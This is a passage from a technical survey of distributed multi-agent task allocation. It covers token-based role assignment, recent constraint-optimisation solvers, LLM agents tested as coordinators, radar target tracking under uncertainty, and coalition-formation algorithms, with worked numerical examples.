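Each role has a single token, and only the agent that holds the token may take the role. Two agents therefore can't take the same role by mistake, and they don't need to exchange messages to prevent it. An agent that receives a token keeps it if its capability for the role exceeds a threshold and it has the time and resources. Otherwise it passes the token to a teammate. An agent that has accepted more roles than it can handle keeps the most valuable combination and passes on the rest.

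The best threshold depends on how much work there is. Suppose 100 agents have capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each can take one role. At a threshold of 0.9, about ten agents qualify, and their average capability is 0.95. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 increases the number who qualify to about fifty but reduces their average capability to 0.75.

| Roles to fill | Total capability, threshold 0.9 | Total capability, threshold 0.5 |
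|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 × 0.95 = 4.75 | 5 × 0.75 = 3.75 |
| 50 | 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 | 50 × 0.75 = 37.5 |

The high threshold works better when there are five roles, but when there are fifty it leaves forty of them unfilled. LA-DCOP therefore calculates its threshold from a rough estimate of the total workload.

Some tasks need several agents at the same time, and an agent could waste time holding one role while the others remain empty. For these tasks, LA-DCOP first sends out "potential" tokens. An agent accepts one to show that it is willing to take the role, and it can do other work until the team has found enough agents for the whole task.

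Scerri and colleagues (2005) ran LA-DCOP with teams of up to 200 agents. It outperformed competing distributed methods while using orders of magnitude fewer messages. Adjusting the threshold was important to its advantage in simulated disaster rescue. However, LA-DCOP doesn't guarantee how close its assignments come to the optimum. Also, if a helicopter crashes while holding the only token for a role, no other agent can take that role until the team notices and issues a new token.

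### Solvers in 2025 and 2026

Most recent work on large problems concerns methods that don't guarantee an optimal solution. In *GDBA Revisited*, Deng, Wang and An (2025) improve GDBA, a local search method that escapes dead ends by adding penalties to costly constraints. They found that on many problems GDBA penalised nearly every constraint by a similar amount, which gave agents little reason to change their choices.

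Their version, DGLS, is more likely to penalise a constraint the closer its cost is to its maximum. Penalties shrink over time, and neighbours update them together so that both use the same costs. In the four-agent example, suppose the team is stuck at all zeros and penalises the x2–x4 constraint twice in a row. Penalties keep 90% of their size each round, so the total penalty is 0.9 + 1 = 1.9. This raises the constraint's effective cost when both values are 0 from 1 to 1 × (1 + 1.9) = 2.9. Differing from x2 costs only 2, so x4 switches to 1 and the search continues.

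Deng and colleagues compared DGLS with DSA, MGM-2, GDBA and damped max-sum. The meeting-scheduling problems had 20 variables, and the others had 100 or 120. They ran each method 20 times on 100 examples of each type of problem. DGLS was about level with damped max-sum on random networks and on networks with a few highly connected agents. Its solutions were 4% to 6% better on grids, 5% to 9% better on meeting schedules and 61% to 66% better on weighted graph colouring. Its advantage therefore depends heavily on the type of problem, and none of the problems involved assigning roles to a team.

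Other recent solvers reduce the time agents spend communicating. *Latency-Aware 2-Opt Monotonic Local Search for Distributed Constraint Optimization* (2025) presents LAMDLS-2, which reaches 2-optimal solutions of similar quality to MGM-2's in less time. For problems where agents only need to satisfy all the constraints, *Dynamic Conflict Clustering with Lightweight Learning and Strategic Repair* (2026) groups agents whose choices conflict and repairs each group. This method succeeded more often than DSA, MGM and GDBA and used far fewer messages, but the tests didn't include real-world problems.

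Satellite scheduling is closer to role assignment because the satellites must decide which of them will make each observation. The method in *Distributed Constraint Optimization via Online Learning and Iterative Pricing* (2026) solves the assignment problem repeatedly. Each agent tracks how well its other options would have done and chooses the better ones more often. On problems based on real satellites, the method fulfilled over 99% of observation requests, compared with 87% for the best existing methods.

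*Dynamic Distributed Constraint Optimization and Metareasoning for Continual, Large-Scale Satellite Operations* (2026) points out that when future tasks are uncertain, solving the problem optimally at each moment doesn't necessarily give the best result over the whole period. For example, a satellite that fills its memory with routine images may have no room when an urgent request arrives. The overall optimum depends on all future changes, so researchers can calculate it only in hindsight, as a benchmark. For large groups of satellites, even that calculation takes too long, so the study uses near-optimal solutions instead.

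### Language models as constraint solvers

LLM agents can try to solve these problems by discussing them with their neighbours. *Symbolic Guidance for LLM Agents in Distributed Multiagent Coordination* (Rachmut, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 15 networks of 16 agents. Neighbours had to choose different colours in the colouring problems, while the matching problems required agents to form pairs, as they would for tasks that need two agents.

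Some agents received only the problem, while others also received part or all of a standard algorithm. The table gives average errors for the best of three models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on a logarithmic scale where 0 is perfect. The easy colouring problem has enough colours for each agent to avoid its neighbours' choices. In the easy matching problem, agents only need to keep pairing up until no more pairs are possible.

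| Guidance | Easy colouring | Easy matching | Three colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.99 | 1.03 | 2.35 |
| individual steps, in words | 0.55 | 0.78 | 1.92 |
| individual steps, in pseudocode | 0.34 | 0.80 | 1.56 |
| whole algorithm, in pseudocode | 0.76 | 2.61 | 1.89 |

Partial guidance helped most with easy colouring, and the full algorithm made matching worse. With only 15 networks, the smaller differences could be due to chance. An ordinary program running the same algorithm solved every easy problem perfectly.

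On harder problems, some Gemini agents did better than a program that searches all the possibilities, but only because both had the same small number of message rounds. The program would have found the optimum with enough time. Gemini 2.5 Flash is well behind the best models of late 2026, which may coordinate better.

These results favour an ordinary solver when a problem is already written as variables and costs. Language models may be more useful for putting problems into that form. Rachmut and colleagues describe an approach called VL-DCOP, in which a language model can turn people's instructions into constraints and let a standard algorithm choose the values. The algorithm optimises whatever costs the model has written, so a misunderstood instruction can still lead to a poor assignment.

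## Tracking moving targets with constraint optimisation

Target tracking has been the main practical test of distributed constraint methods. Sensors have to agree on where to look, and the right answer changes whenever a target moves. Much of this work began with a challenge problem from DARPA, the US military's research agency.

### The sensor challenge problem

Radar nodes stay at fixed points while targets move among them. According to Agents @ USC's *DYNAMITE* project page, each node has a radio and a Doppler radar with three heads that each cover 120 degrees. A node can use only one head at a time, so it covers only a third of its surroundings at any moment.

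One measurement shows only that the target lies somewhere on an ellipse. A program called the tracker combines measurements from several nodes and finds where their ellipses cross. An accurate track requires at least three nodes to measure the target at the same time. A node's role at any moment is therefore to help track one target by watching one sector.

The nodes can't always tell each other where to look, because a reading gives a target's distance and speed but not its exact position. Suppose node A1 detects a target in its sector 0. That sector overlaps with only one of A4's sectors, so A1 can ask A4 to turn that one on. But it overlaps with two of A2's sectors, and A1 doesn't know which of them contains the target. The nodes have to start the task to find out exactly what it is. *Dynamic Distributed Resource Allocation*, by Modi, Jung and colleagues, gives a similar case from disaster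 rescue, in which a fire engine receives a report that identifies the area of a fire but not the building.

### Targets as constraints

In *A Dynamic Distributed Constraint Satisfaction Approach to Resource Allocation*, Modi, Jung and colleagues (2001) define a task as a target in a particular area. Each task has a list of minimal sets, which are the smallest groups of nodes and sectors that can track the target. If four nodes can see it and any three are enough, there are four minimal sets. A solution picks one minimal set for each target without using any node twice.

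Nobody knows in advance where the targets will be, so the constraints have to change during the search. Modi and colleagues write each changeable constraint as a pair (P, C), where C must hold only while condition P is true. For example, P might be "node A1 detects a target in sector 0" and C might be "A1 must serve a target in sector 0". The nodes keep checking P even after they have found a solution. They may have to search again when a constraint is added, but removing one never invalidates a solution.

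In the simpler of the two translations, each node has one variable, whose value specifies a sector, a target and whether the node detects anything there. This translation assigns every node that could help, so a target that needs three nodes may get four. It works only if targets never compete for nodes.

The other translation gives a node one variable for each target it might help to track. The value is either a minimal set or "not present", and all the nodes involved with a target must choose the same value. In CSPLib, an online collection of constraint problems, Wahbi describes a case that needs this approach. Six sensors stand in two rows of three. Sensors 1, 2, 4 and 5 can detect one target, and sensors 2, 3, 5 and 6 can detect the other. Sensors 1 and 4 must track the first target and sensors 3 and 6 the second, so sensors 2 and 5 must take one target each.

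If any three nodes in range can track a target, a central program can solve the problem in polynomial time. If only particular combinations can, deciding whether the team can track every target is NP-complete. Modi and colleagues' formal condition for a solution to exist is too weak, because it applies only to pairs of targets. For example, eight nodes that can all see three targets can track any two of them, but tracking all three would require a ninth.

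Modi and colleagues tested the second translation in a simulator with 4 to 16 nodes and one to four targets. The average error was between 2.50 and 3.24 units. Experts considered errors of up to 3 acceptable, and three of the six set-ups slightly exceeded that. Nodes sent more messages when targets competed for them. Six nodes with two competing targets sent about 45 messages each, while eight nodes with two targets that didn't compete sent about 17 each. Four real nodes also tracked a moving target in government trials in 2000, but the researchers dealt with noise and communication failures outside the constraint framework.

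### When sensors run short

Suppose there are only four sensors, all of which can see both targets. Each target needs three, so the team would need six. A constraint satisfaction method reports that there is no solution, which doesn't help the sensors decide what to do. Scerri, Modi and colleagues, in *Applying Constraint Reasoning to Real-world Distributed Task Allocation*, therefore turn the problem into a DCOP by giving each target a cost for ignoring it. If these costs are 70 and 50, the options are:

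| Target 1 | Target 2 | Sensors needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| tracked | tracked | 6 | impossible |
| tracked | ignored | 3 | 50 |
| ignored | tracked | 3 | 70 |
| ignored | ignored | 0 | 120 |

The team should drop target 2. The fourth sensor can't locate it alone, but can improve the track of target 1 or search for new targets.

In a larger example, nine nodes form a three-by-three grid with one target in each of its four squares. Each target needs three nodes, and only the nodes at the corners of its square can help track it. Any three squares have just eight corners between them, so the nine nodes can track at most two targets. If the penalties for ignoring the targets are 50, 70, 80 and 20, the best choice is to track the two with penalties of 70 and 80.

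The rule that a target needs three sensors is itself a simplification. Fitzpatrick and Meertens (2002), in *Scalable, Anytime Constraint Optimization through Iterated, Peer-to-Peer Interaction in Sparsely-Connected Networks*, suggest a smooth curve instead. If x is the summed quality of the individual measurements, the combined quality is

x⁴ / (2⁴ + x⁴).

If each sensor contributes 1, one sensor gives 0.06, two give 0.50, three give 0.84 and four give 0.94. With two equally important targets, putting two sensors on each gives a total of 1.00, compared with 0.94 for putting all four on one. But if the targets have weights of 70 and 50, putting all four sensors on the first gives 65.9, while splitting them evenly gives 60. Whether to drop a target therefore depends on how much a poor track is worth.

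### A probability layer under the optimiser

The optimiser needs a list of the targets present, but noisy radars can't reliably supply one. In *Are multiagent algorithms relevant for real hardware?*, Scerri, Modi and colleagues (2003) added a lower layer to each node that estimates which targets are present. Adopt-SC runs above this layer and is a version of Adopt that uses more memory to avoid repeating parts of its search.

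For each place where a target might be, the lower layer keeps a probability that one is there. It counts the target as absent if the probability is below 0.2, as present if it is above 0.8, and otherwise as unknown. When a node makes an observation O, it updates the probability of target T by Bayes' rule:

Pr(T | O) = Pr(O | T) × Pr(T) / Pr(O).

In the paper's sensor model, a target at one location produces the strongest type of reading 13% of the time, and such readings make up 2% of all readings. If the node had given the target a probability of 0.1, one of these readings raises it to 0.13 × 0.1 / 0.02 = 0.65. The target's status then changes from absent to unknown, and further evidence could raise the probability above 0.8. At another location, a target never produces a reading stronger than noise, so the node has to rely on other nodes to detect it.

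Overheard messages provide some of this evidence. If another node reports that it is tracking a target, or deliberately ignoring it, the message implies that the node considers the target present. Using these messages requires no extra communication, but it could let errors circulate. Node B may report a target only because of an earlier message from node A. If A then treats B's report as independent confirmation, a false alarm becomes more convincing with each repetition.

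The lower layer also uses the fact that a moving target is likely to be in an adjacent position at the next step. It updates the optimiser only when a target's status changes, so the optimiser can treat the targets as known.

This simplification loses information. Suppose a node must choose between a target worth 50 that is present with probability 0.95 and one worth 55 that is present with probability 0.82. The optimiser treats both as present and chooses the second, although the first has the higher expected value (47.5 against 45.1). If an unknown target is more important than the one a node is tracking, the node occasionally checks for it.

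The optimiser's answer may arrive after the target has moved, or rest on a false reading, so the lower layer compares each suggested sector with what the node detects. If the node detects a target there, it follows the suggestion. If not, the lower layer takes control and points the radar where a reading would best establish which targets are present. If it finds several targets, it can only choose among them at random, because it has no information about what the whole team needs. The optimiser regains control once it suggests a sector that contains a target.

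### Four radars and a toy train

The researchers tested their system in a small, noisy room, using four radars arranged in a diamond to follow a toy train around an oval track. The two radars at the ends of the room could always keep the same sector on, while the two at the sides had to switch between two sectors as the train moved.

The researchers counted how many measurements the radars took of the train. They didn't compare the accuracy of the tracks, because that also depended on the tracker. Each method ran three times for 20 minutes:

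| Method | How the side radars chose a sector | Average number of measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | never switched; both faced the same end, or one faced each end | intermediate |
| Local | switched whenever their own readings lost the train | lowest |
| Adopt-SC | coordinated with the other nodes, with timeouts of 1, 2 or 5 seconds | highest |

The methods all averaged between 1,350 and 1,750 measurements, so the best took at most about 30% more than the worst. The local method did worse than never switching, because one false reading could keep a radar on the wrong sector for a long time. Adopt-SC's results varied with the timeout. The researchers couldn't fully explain why, but suspected a link with the train's speed.

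This is limited evidence for the optimiser. There was only one train, so no target had to be dropped, and only two of the radars had a real choice of sector.

The experiment also provides no evidence for the probability layer. In *Applying Constraint Reasoning to Real-world Distributed Task Allocation*, an earlier account of the same experiment, Scerri and colleagues explain that they finished that layer only after losing access to the hardware. During the tests, the nodes treated raw readings as proof that a target was present or absent, and assumed each other's messages were correct. The results therefore support sharing information between nodes, but not the use of Bayes' rule or the limits of 0.2 and 0.8. The researchers reported only promising early simulations of the complete system.

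Fitzpatrick and Meertens avoid waiting for an optimiser by using a local search like DSA, in which nodes broadcast their measurements and plans to their neighbours. Every node always has a plan to follow, even if it isn't the best one. In simulations with eight sensors in a 40-metre-square room, the typical error was about 0.6 metres for one target and 0.9 metres for two, compared with the tracker's own limit of about 0.5 metres.

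### Uncertain and changing constraints

Instead of adding a separate layer, researchers can put uncertainty into the constraint problem itself. In a stochastic DCOP, costs depend on random events as well as on the agents' choices, and the agents must choose before they know what will happen. Léauté and Faltings, in *Distributed Constraint Optimization under Stochastic Uncertainty*, compare three ways to judge such choices. Suppose a sensor team must choose one of three settings before a target moves north, east or south:

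| Setting | North (probability 0.4) | East (0.3) | South (0.3) | Average cost | Worst cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.0 | 10 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 9 | 3.8 | 9 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5 |

Setting B has the lowest average cost and C the lowest worst-case cost. A is most likely to turn out best, because it has the lowest cost whenever the target goes north. Nguyen, Yeoh and Lau point out in *Stochastic dominance in stochastic DCOPs for risk-sensitive applications* that the choice with the best average can be very risky.

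Léauté and Faltings tested their methods on delivery companies that had to divide up customers whose exact locations they didn't know. In one method, the companies didn't tell each other how their costs depended on those locations. This method found the plan with the lowest worst-case cost in 9 of 11 problems and came within 1.2% of that cost in the other two. It needed roughly half as many route calculations as a method that guarantees the optimum. When the companies shared the information about their costs, they found the best plan in all 11 problems but sent roughly 6 to 11 times as much data.

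A dynamic DCOP represents a changing problem as a series of constraint problems. According to *Conditional Max-Sum for Asynchronous Multiagent Decision Making*, most methods solve each new problem as it arrives and don't model how the problem will change. *Proactive Dynamic Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (Hoang, Fioretto and colleagues, 2022) includes the probabilities of future changes and a penalty for switching solutions.

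For example, a weather radar might score 10, 8 and 10 over three periods for watching area A, and 0, 11 and 4 for watching area B. Each switch subtracts 2. If the radar's area is chosen one period at a time, it starts at A, moves to B for the second period because 11 − 2 is more than 8, and then moves back. It scores 10 + 11 + 10 − 4 = 27, while staying at A would have scored 28.

Reacting to changes can still work well if agents repair the old solution instead of starting again. *Dynamic Distributed Constraint Optimization and Metareasoning for Continual, Large-Scale Satellite Operations* tests this on simulated satellites whose observation requests change during the day. With 108 satellites, repaired schedules fell 0.14% short of the optimum, while schedules rebuilt from scratch fell 0.48% short. Repair also needed 40% less message data. Satellites that filled their schedules at random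 without communicating fell 15% short.

Coordination mattered much less in a constellation of 200 satellites with fewer requests, where random schedules fell only 2.5% short and repaired schedules fell 1.9% short. The satellites could also skip replanning when it was unlikely to be worthwhile. When few requests changed, this cut messages by 20% to 70% with almost no loss of completed observations.

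In exploration-based DCOPs, agents don't know the cost or reward of an option until they try it. In *DCOPs Meet the Real World*, Jain, Taylor and colleagues (2009) studied mobile robots that try to maximise the strength of their radio links over a limited time. Indoors, moving a robot a few centimetres can change the signal unpredictably.

Suppose a robot's current position gives a signal of 100 per round, and a new one is equally likely to give 80 or 120. With ten rounds left, staying gives a total of 1,000. Trying one new position and keeping the better of the two for the remaining nine rounds gives 100 + 9 × 110 = 1,090 on average. In the last round, trying a new position gives 100 on average, the same as staying.

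In simulations, the best strategy was usually to recalculate the value of exploring after every move. The researchers tested this strategy on three mobile robots and a fixed radio, comparing it with a simpler rule that assumes every untried position is average. The strategy did better than the rule when the robots formed a chain or a random network, and worse when every robot had a link to every other. Both methods improved on the starting positions, but there were too few trials to show reliably which was better. Jain and colleagues call this the first test of DCOPs on physical distributed hardware, although the toy-train experiment came earlier.

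### Tracking in 2026

Many recent tracking methods replace explicit constraint tables with the assumption that rewards are submodular, meaning that another sensor adds less when others are already covering the same targets. In the 2026 study *Submodular Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Effective Online Distributed Task Allocation*, robots that learned to track targets in a simulated area 100 metres square stayed about as close to their targets as robots under a central greedy planner. The value of tracking a target depended on the closest robot within range, so one robot per target could be enough.

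The radar problem doesn't fit this assumption because the first two sensors add little and the third makes an accurate track possible. A greedy method that adds one sensor at a time could therefore rate the first as barely worth assigning.

*Optimistic Distributed Submodular Coordination with Applications to Multi-Target Tracking with Multiple Robots* (2026) allows for wrong predictions, which might send a robot away from its target, and for communication networks that have split into separate parts. After the targets move, each robot can work out how well its other options would have done. The simulations use 20 or 50 robots, and a quarter of the targets try to escape. Such targets are difficult for the stochastic and proactive DCOPs described above, because those models assume that the agents' choices don't affect the probabilities of random events.

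*Distributed Multi-Sensor Control for Multi-Target Tracking Using Adaptive Complementary Fusion* (2026) keeps the older idea of sensors improving a shared plan through local choices. Its mobile sensors use coordinate descent, which improves one part of a plan while holding the rest fixed. In simulations, this method tracked targets more accurately than competing methods and with less computation.

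### Uncertainty that remains

Constraint methods can represent uncertainty about tasks in detail, but only for tasks that someone has listed in advance. The radar nodes can assign each known location a probability that it contains a target. A new kind of job has no variable, so a person or another program must first add it to the problem.

Stochastic DCOPs model uncertain outcomes, but in the version described here the agents decide only once. The team can send a spare scout in case the first fails, but it can't plan to send a replacement later.

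Exploration reduces uncertainty about capabilities if what agents learn remains true. The robots can return to a good position because they assume its signal will be the same if their neighbours haven't moved. An agent whose performance varies between attempts would need repeated trials.

Observation uncertainty is especially damaging when a task needs several agents at once. If one of three radars misses the message to switch sectors, the other two may no longer be able to locate the target. The probability layer can help a node detect that its own sector is empty, but it can't help the node detect that a teammate missed a message.

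Commitment uncertainty receives the least attention, because these methods assume that all agents want the lowest total cost and report their costs honestly. Standard DCOP methods have no payments to encourage honesty when agents have different owners.

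## Forming coalitions for shared tasks

The radar nodes could look up which groups were able to track a target because someone had listed those groups in advance. Many tasks that need several agents have no such list, so the team has to work out which agents should combine. Gerkey and Matarić equated this class of problem with set partitioning.

### What a coalition is worth

A coalition is a group of agents that carries out a task together. Sandholm, Larson and colleagues (1999), in *Coalition structure generation with worst case guarantees*, define a coalition structure as a division of all the agents into coalitions, so that each agent belongs to exactly one, possibly on its own. The value of a structure is the sum of the values of its coalitions. Suppose A is worth 3 alone, B and C are worth 2 each, A and B together are worth 6, any other pair is worth 4, and all three together are worth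 7. There are five possible structures:

| Structure | Value |
|---|---|
| everyone alone | 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 |
| A with B, C alone | 6 + 2 = 8 |
| A with C, B alone | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| B with C, A alone | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| all together | 7 |

Game theorists have often assumed that two groups never lose by merging, which would make a single large coalition best. Sandholm and colleagues object that coordination takes messages and computation, and a big group may run out of time for both. Here, adding C to the group of A and B lowers the total from 8 to 7.

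This model gives each coalition one fixed value, which isn't enough when coalitions share a list of tasks, because the same group may be good at one task and poor at another. *Anytime and Efficient Coalition Formation with Spatial and Temporal Constraints* (Capezzuto, Tarapore and Ramchurn, 2020) therefore defines the value as u(C, v), the amount of work that coalition C does on task v per unit of time.

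Adding fixed values can also count a task twice. If A and B are worth 6 because they would carry a stretcher, and C is worth 2 because it would drag the same stretcher alone, the structure in the second row is worth 6, not 8. Sandholm and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that a coalition's value doesn't depend on what other agents do.

### Choosing the cheapest coalition first

Shehory and Kraus (1998), in *Methods for task allocation via agent coalition formation*, gave agents a way to form coalitions for a list of tasks without a central planner. To keep the number of possible groups manageable, no coalition may have more than k members. The agents then proceed as follows:

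1. They divide the possible coalitions among themselves, so that one agent is responsible for evaluating each. Twenty agents with k = 3 can form 1,350 coalitions, or about 68 per agent.
2. For each coalition on its list, an agent works out which of the remaining tasks the coalition could do most cheaply.
3. The agents compare their results and form the coalition with the lowest cost per member.
4. Its members leave the pool and its task comes off the list. The agents recalculate the values of any coalitions that were counting on that task, and start the next round.

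For example, A and B could carry a stretcher at a cost of 6 or clear debris at a cost of 7. C and D could carry the stretcher for 8 or clear the debris for 10, and no other group can do either task. A and B have the lowest cost per member, 3, for carrying the stretcher, so they take that task. C and D had also planned to carry the stretcher and must now recalculate. They clear the debris for 10, which brings the total to 16, whereas the opposite assignment would have cost 15.

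The running time is O(n^k m) for n agents and m tasks. With k = 3, doubling the number of agents multiplies the work by about eight, while doubling the number of tasks doubles it. The agents can stop after any round and keep the coalitions they have formed, so this is an anytime algorithm.

Shehory and Kraus also show that the cost of the result is at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k times the lowest possible cost, where k is the maximum coalition size. This factor grows with the logarithm of k and is 1.83 for k = 3 and 2.93 for k = 10. The same bound is known from set covering, the problem of covering all the items in a list with the lowest-cost collection of sets.

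In set covering, however, the sets may overlap. If each agent can join only one coalition, first choosing the one with the lowest cost per member can rule out a much better one. Suppose every agent must end up in a coalition, A costs 1 alone, B costs 100 alone, and the two cost 3 together. A alone has the lowest cost per member, so it is chosen first. B must then work alone, which brings the total cost to 101. If A could also join a second coalition, B could still work with it at a cost of 3, and the total would be 4.

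### Overlapping coalitions and ordered tasks

Shehory and Kraus (1996), in *Formation of overlapping coalitions for precedence-ordered task-execution among autonomous agents*, argued that limiting each agent to one coalition can waste its resources. A fire engine with 1,000 litres of water may need only 300 for one fire. When coalitions can overlap, the agents subtract only what a task uses, so the engine can join another coalition with its remaining 700 litres.

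If agents can divide all their resources freely in this way, only the team's totals matter. *Optimising Social Welfare in Multi-Resource Threshold Task Games* uses this to turn the choice of tasks into a knapsack problem, which means choosing the most valuable set of items that fits within a limited capacity. For example, a team with 10 units of water should choose two tasks that are each worth 5 and need 5 units over a single task that is worth 9 and needs 7. The problem is still NP-hard, but the running time of the proposed algorithms doesn't depend on the number of agents. The simplification is less useful for robots, because a fire engine can divide its water between two fires but can't be at both at once.

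Some tasks can't start until others are finished. Shehory and Kraus handle this by evaluating a task together with everything that must come before it. Digging out a survivor might cost 3, but if the team first has to prop up a wall at a cost of 8, the rescue counts as 11, so a different rescue that costs 7 comes first. If the team props up the wall for another reason, the cost of digging out the survivor falls to 3.

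### Low cost is not high utility

Travis Service and Julie Adams showed in 2011 that a guarantee about cost may be a poor guide to how much the team achieves. Suppose the cost of a coalition is the reciprocal of its utility, so more useful coalitions have lower costs. Two coalitions worth 10 and 1 then cost 1/10 + 1/1 = 1.1 and have a combined utility of 11. Two coalitions worth 4 each cost 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5 and have a combined utility of only 8. Minimising cost selects the second pair, because the coalition worth 1 adds so much to the first pair's cost.

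They changed the algorithm so that the agents form the coalition with the highest utility in each round. The new version takes no longer than the original and guarantees at least 1/(k + 1) of the best possible utility. When the agents form a coalition of at most k members, they rule out at most k coalitions in the best allocation that share a member with it, and one more that would have done the same task. None of these k + 1 coalitions can be worth more than the one formed, or the agents would have chosen it instead.

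With k = 2, the guarantee is a third of the best total value, and the result can be close to that. Suppose A and B together are worth 10 on task 1. In the best allocation, A and C do task 2, B and D do task 3, and E and F do task 1, and each pair is worth 9. If A and B are chosen first and no other agents can do tasks 2 and 3, those tasks are left undone and the team gets 10 instead of 27.

Service and Adams proved that even a rough approximation is hard when coalition size is unlimited. With m tasks, a team that does only its most valuable task achieves at least 1/m of the optimum, and no polynomial-time method can guarantee substantially more unless P = NP. The problem is often easier for real teams because many of their members are identical. With ten robots of one type and ten of another, a planner only has to track how many of each are left, which gives 11 × 11 = 121 possibilities instead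 of about a million subsets. Service and Adams's method finds the optimum in polynomial time when the number of types is fixed.

### Searching for the best structure

Other researchers left out the tasks and looked for the best coalition structure when the value of every coalition is known. Ten agents can form 1,023 coalitions but 115,975 structures, and Sandholm and colleagues considered it impractical to list all the structures for more than about 15 agents.

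"Coalition Structure Generation with Worst Case Guarantees" (Sandholm et al., 1999) proves that a search can guarantee a fixed share of the optimal value after examining a small fraction of the possible coalition structures, which are the ways of dividing the agents into groups. The search starts with the structure in which all the agents work together, then examines every division into two groups. For ten agents that makes 512 structures, or 0.44% of the total, and every possible coalition appears in at least one of them. If no values are negative, no single coalition can therefore be worth more than the best structure found. The optimal structure contains at most ten coalitions, so the best structure found must have at least a tenth of the optimal value. No method that examines fewer structures can guarantee any fixed share.

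Checking one more structure, in which every agent works alone, raises the guarantee from a tenth to a fifth of the best possible value. This is because the best structure could contain ten lone agents but at most five larger groups, and the lone agents' total value is now known. Reaching a third takes another 795 structures. The guarantee improves quickly at first, but a team would rarely be satisfied with a third of what it could achieve.

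Dynamic programming finds the optimum without listing every coalition structure. It starts with the smallest groups and compares each group's value as one coalition with the best result from splitting it in two. In the three-agent example, A and C are worth 4 together and 5 apart, so the program records 5 for that pair. For all three agents, it compares 7 for staying together with 6 + 2 = 8, 5 + 2 = 7 and 4 + 3 = 7 for the possible splits. With n agents, the number of steps grows as 3^n, which is about 59,000 for ten agents and 3.5 billion for twenty.

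In *Near-Optimal Anytime Coalition Structure Generation* (2007), Rahwan, Ramchurn and colleagues avoid much of this work by grouping structures by the sizes of their coalitions. Twenty agents have only 627 such size patterns. For each pattern, the program adds up the highest values of coalitions of those sizes to get an upper limit on the pattern's value. In the three-agent example, the limit for a pair and a lone agent is 6 + 3 = 9, although that counts A twice. The limit is 7 both for three lone agents and for the full group, so the search can discard those two patterns once it finds the structure worth 8.

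With 20 agents, the program found structures worth at least 99% of the optimum in about 0.11 seconds, while dynamic programming took about 43 minutes to find the optimum. The test values were random and spread evenly. Rahwan and colleagues suggest this may have kept the upper limits unusually close to the true maximums. When they required a guaranteed optimum, their program was faster than dynamic programming only for teams of fewer than 14 agents.

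Both methods need a value for every coalition before they can start. For robots, calculating each value may be a planning problem in itself. Shehory and Kraus's limit on coalition size excludes some possible solutions but avoids most of these calculations.

### Robots can't lend their sensors

In the original algorithm, a coalition can do a task if its members' combined resources are large enough. This makes sense for software agents that can transfer money or computing time to each other, but a robot can't give its camera to a teammate. If a task needs a camera and a gripper on the same arm, one robot with a camera and another with a gripper can't do it, even though they have the required equipment between them.

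Lovekesh Vig and Julie Adams adapted the algorithm to robots in 2006 by adding constraints on where the equipment must be, such as which sensors must be on the same robot and which must be on different ones. To move a large box, for example, two robots might push while a third watches the goal, which the box hides from the other two. The program checks that a coalition can satisfy these constraints before treating it as capable.

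A later approach describes tasks by the services they need, such as two pushers and one watcher, and lets each robot provide only one service at a time. A robot that can either push or watch therefore fills only one of these roles, whereas adding up the robots' capabilities would count it twice.

Robots also need time to reach their tasks. In the model of Capezzuto and colleagues, which comes from simulated disaster rescue, each task has a location, an amount of work and a deadline. For example, a fire might need 60 units of work by time 10, and two fire engines might each do 5 units per time step. The first engine can arrive at time 2, so alone it would finish only 40 units by the deadline. The second can arrive at time 4 and add up to 30 units, so together they can put out the fire at time 9.

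For each task, the CFLA2 algorithm looks for the smallest coalition that can meet the deadline and, among coalitions of that size, picks the one that would finish soonest. It then estimates how many other tasks the team could still complete afterwards, and starts with the task that leaves the most others achievable. This look-ahead is slow, and it loses its value when new tasks can appear at any time. In tests with settings that favoured looking ahead, a simpler algorithm, CCF, still completed up to 10% more tasks than CFLA2 and up to 30% more than the older version of the look-ahead method. CCF was also up to four orders of magnitude faster than that older version.

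### Learning about partners

All these methods assume that agents know what a coalition would achieve, but an agent may know little about partners it has never worked with. In work that began in 2004, Georgios Chalkiadakis and Craig Boutilier had each agent assign probabilities to its potential partners' types, such as skilled or unskilled. After a coalition acts, its members use Bayes' rule to update those probabilities based on the result.

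Suppose skilled partners succeed 80% of the time and unskilled ones 20%, and partner B is equally likely to be either. B's chance of success is 0.5. After one success, B is skilled with probability 0.8, and its chance of succeeding again is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Partner C is known to succeed 55% of the time. For a single job, C is the better choice. For two jobs, an agent can try B first, keep B after a success and switch to C after a failure. This gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.68 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 1.115 expected successes, slightly more than the 1.10 from choosing C twice. An agent that always picks the partner with the best current estimate would choose C both times and never learn whether B is skilled.

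Larger coalitions make learning harder because their members share one result. If a job succeeds only when both B and C are skilled, and each is skilled with probability 0.5, a failure lowers the probability for each to 1/3. It also links the two, because if B later proves to be skilled, C must have caused the failure. An agent that stored only the two separate probabilities would miss this. Tracking all such links soon takes a lot of computation, as does planning which partners to try, so Chalkiadakis and Boutilier also developed approximations.

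In 2003, Sarit Kraus, Onn Shehory and Gilad Taase studied how companies form coalitions when each knows its own costs but not those of the others. A client offers a known payment for a job with several parts, and the companies have a limited time to form a coalition to do it. The researchers gave the companies a negotiation procedure and simple rules for choosing partners. In simulations, the companies' total payoff came very close to the best that the researchers could measure.

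Private costs also make it hard to agree on how to share the payment, a problem the same researchers studied a year later. Suppose a job pays 100 and costs one company 20 and the other 30, leaving a profit of 50 to share. If each underestimates the other's cost by 10, each believes the profit is 60 and asks for its own cost plus 30. Their requests of 50 and 60 exceed the payment, and the deal fails. If each accepts 5 less, they ask for 45 and 55, and the deal can go ahead. In the experiments, companies that made this kind of compromise increased the total payoff when time was short and information incomplete.

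### Agents that choose their own coalition

A team of hundreds of robots can avoid a joint search if each robot joins whichever task it prefers. *Anonymous Hedonic Game for Task Allocation in a Large-Scale Multiple Agent System* (2017) introduced one such method, GRAPE. Each agent ranks combinations of a task and a number of participants, and the agents keep switching coalitions until none prefers another coalition to its own, which is called a Nash-stable partition.

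For example, three agents start on a task worth 12 and split the value equally, getting 4 each. A second task worth 6 is free, so one agent moves there and gets 6. The two who stay now also get 6 each, and no one can gain by moving again.

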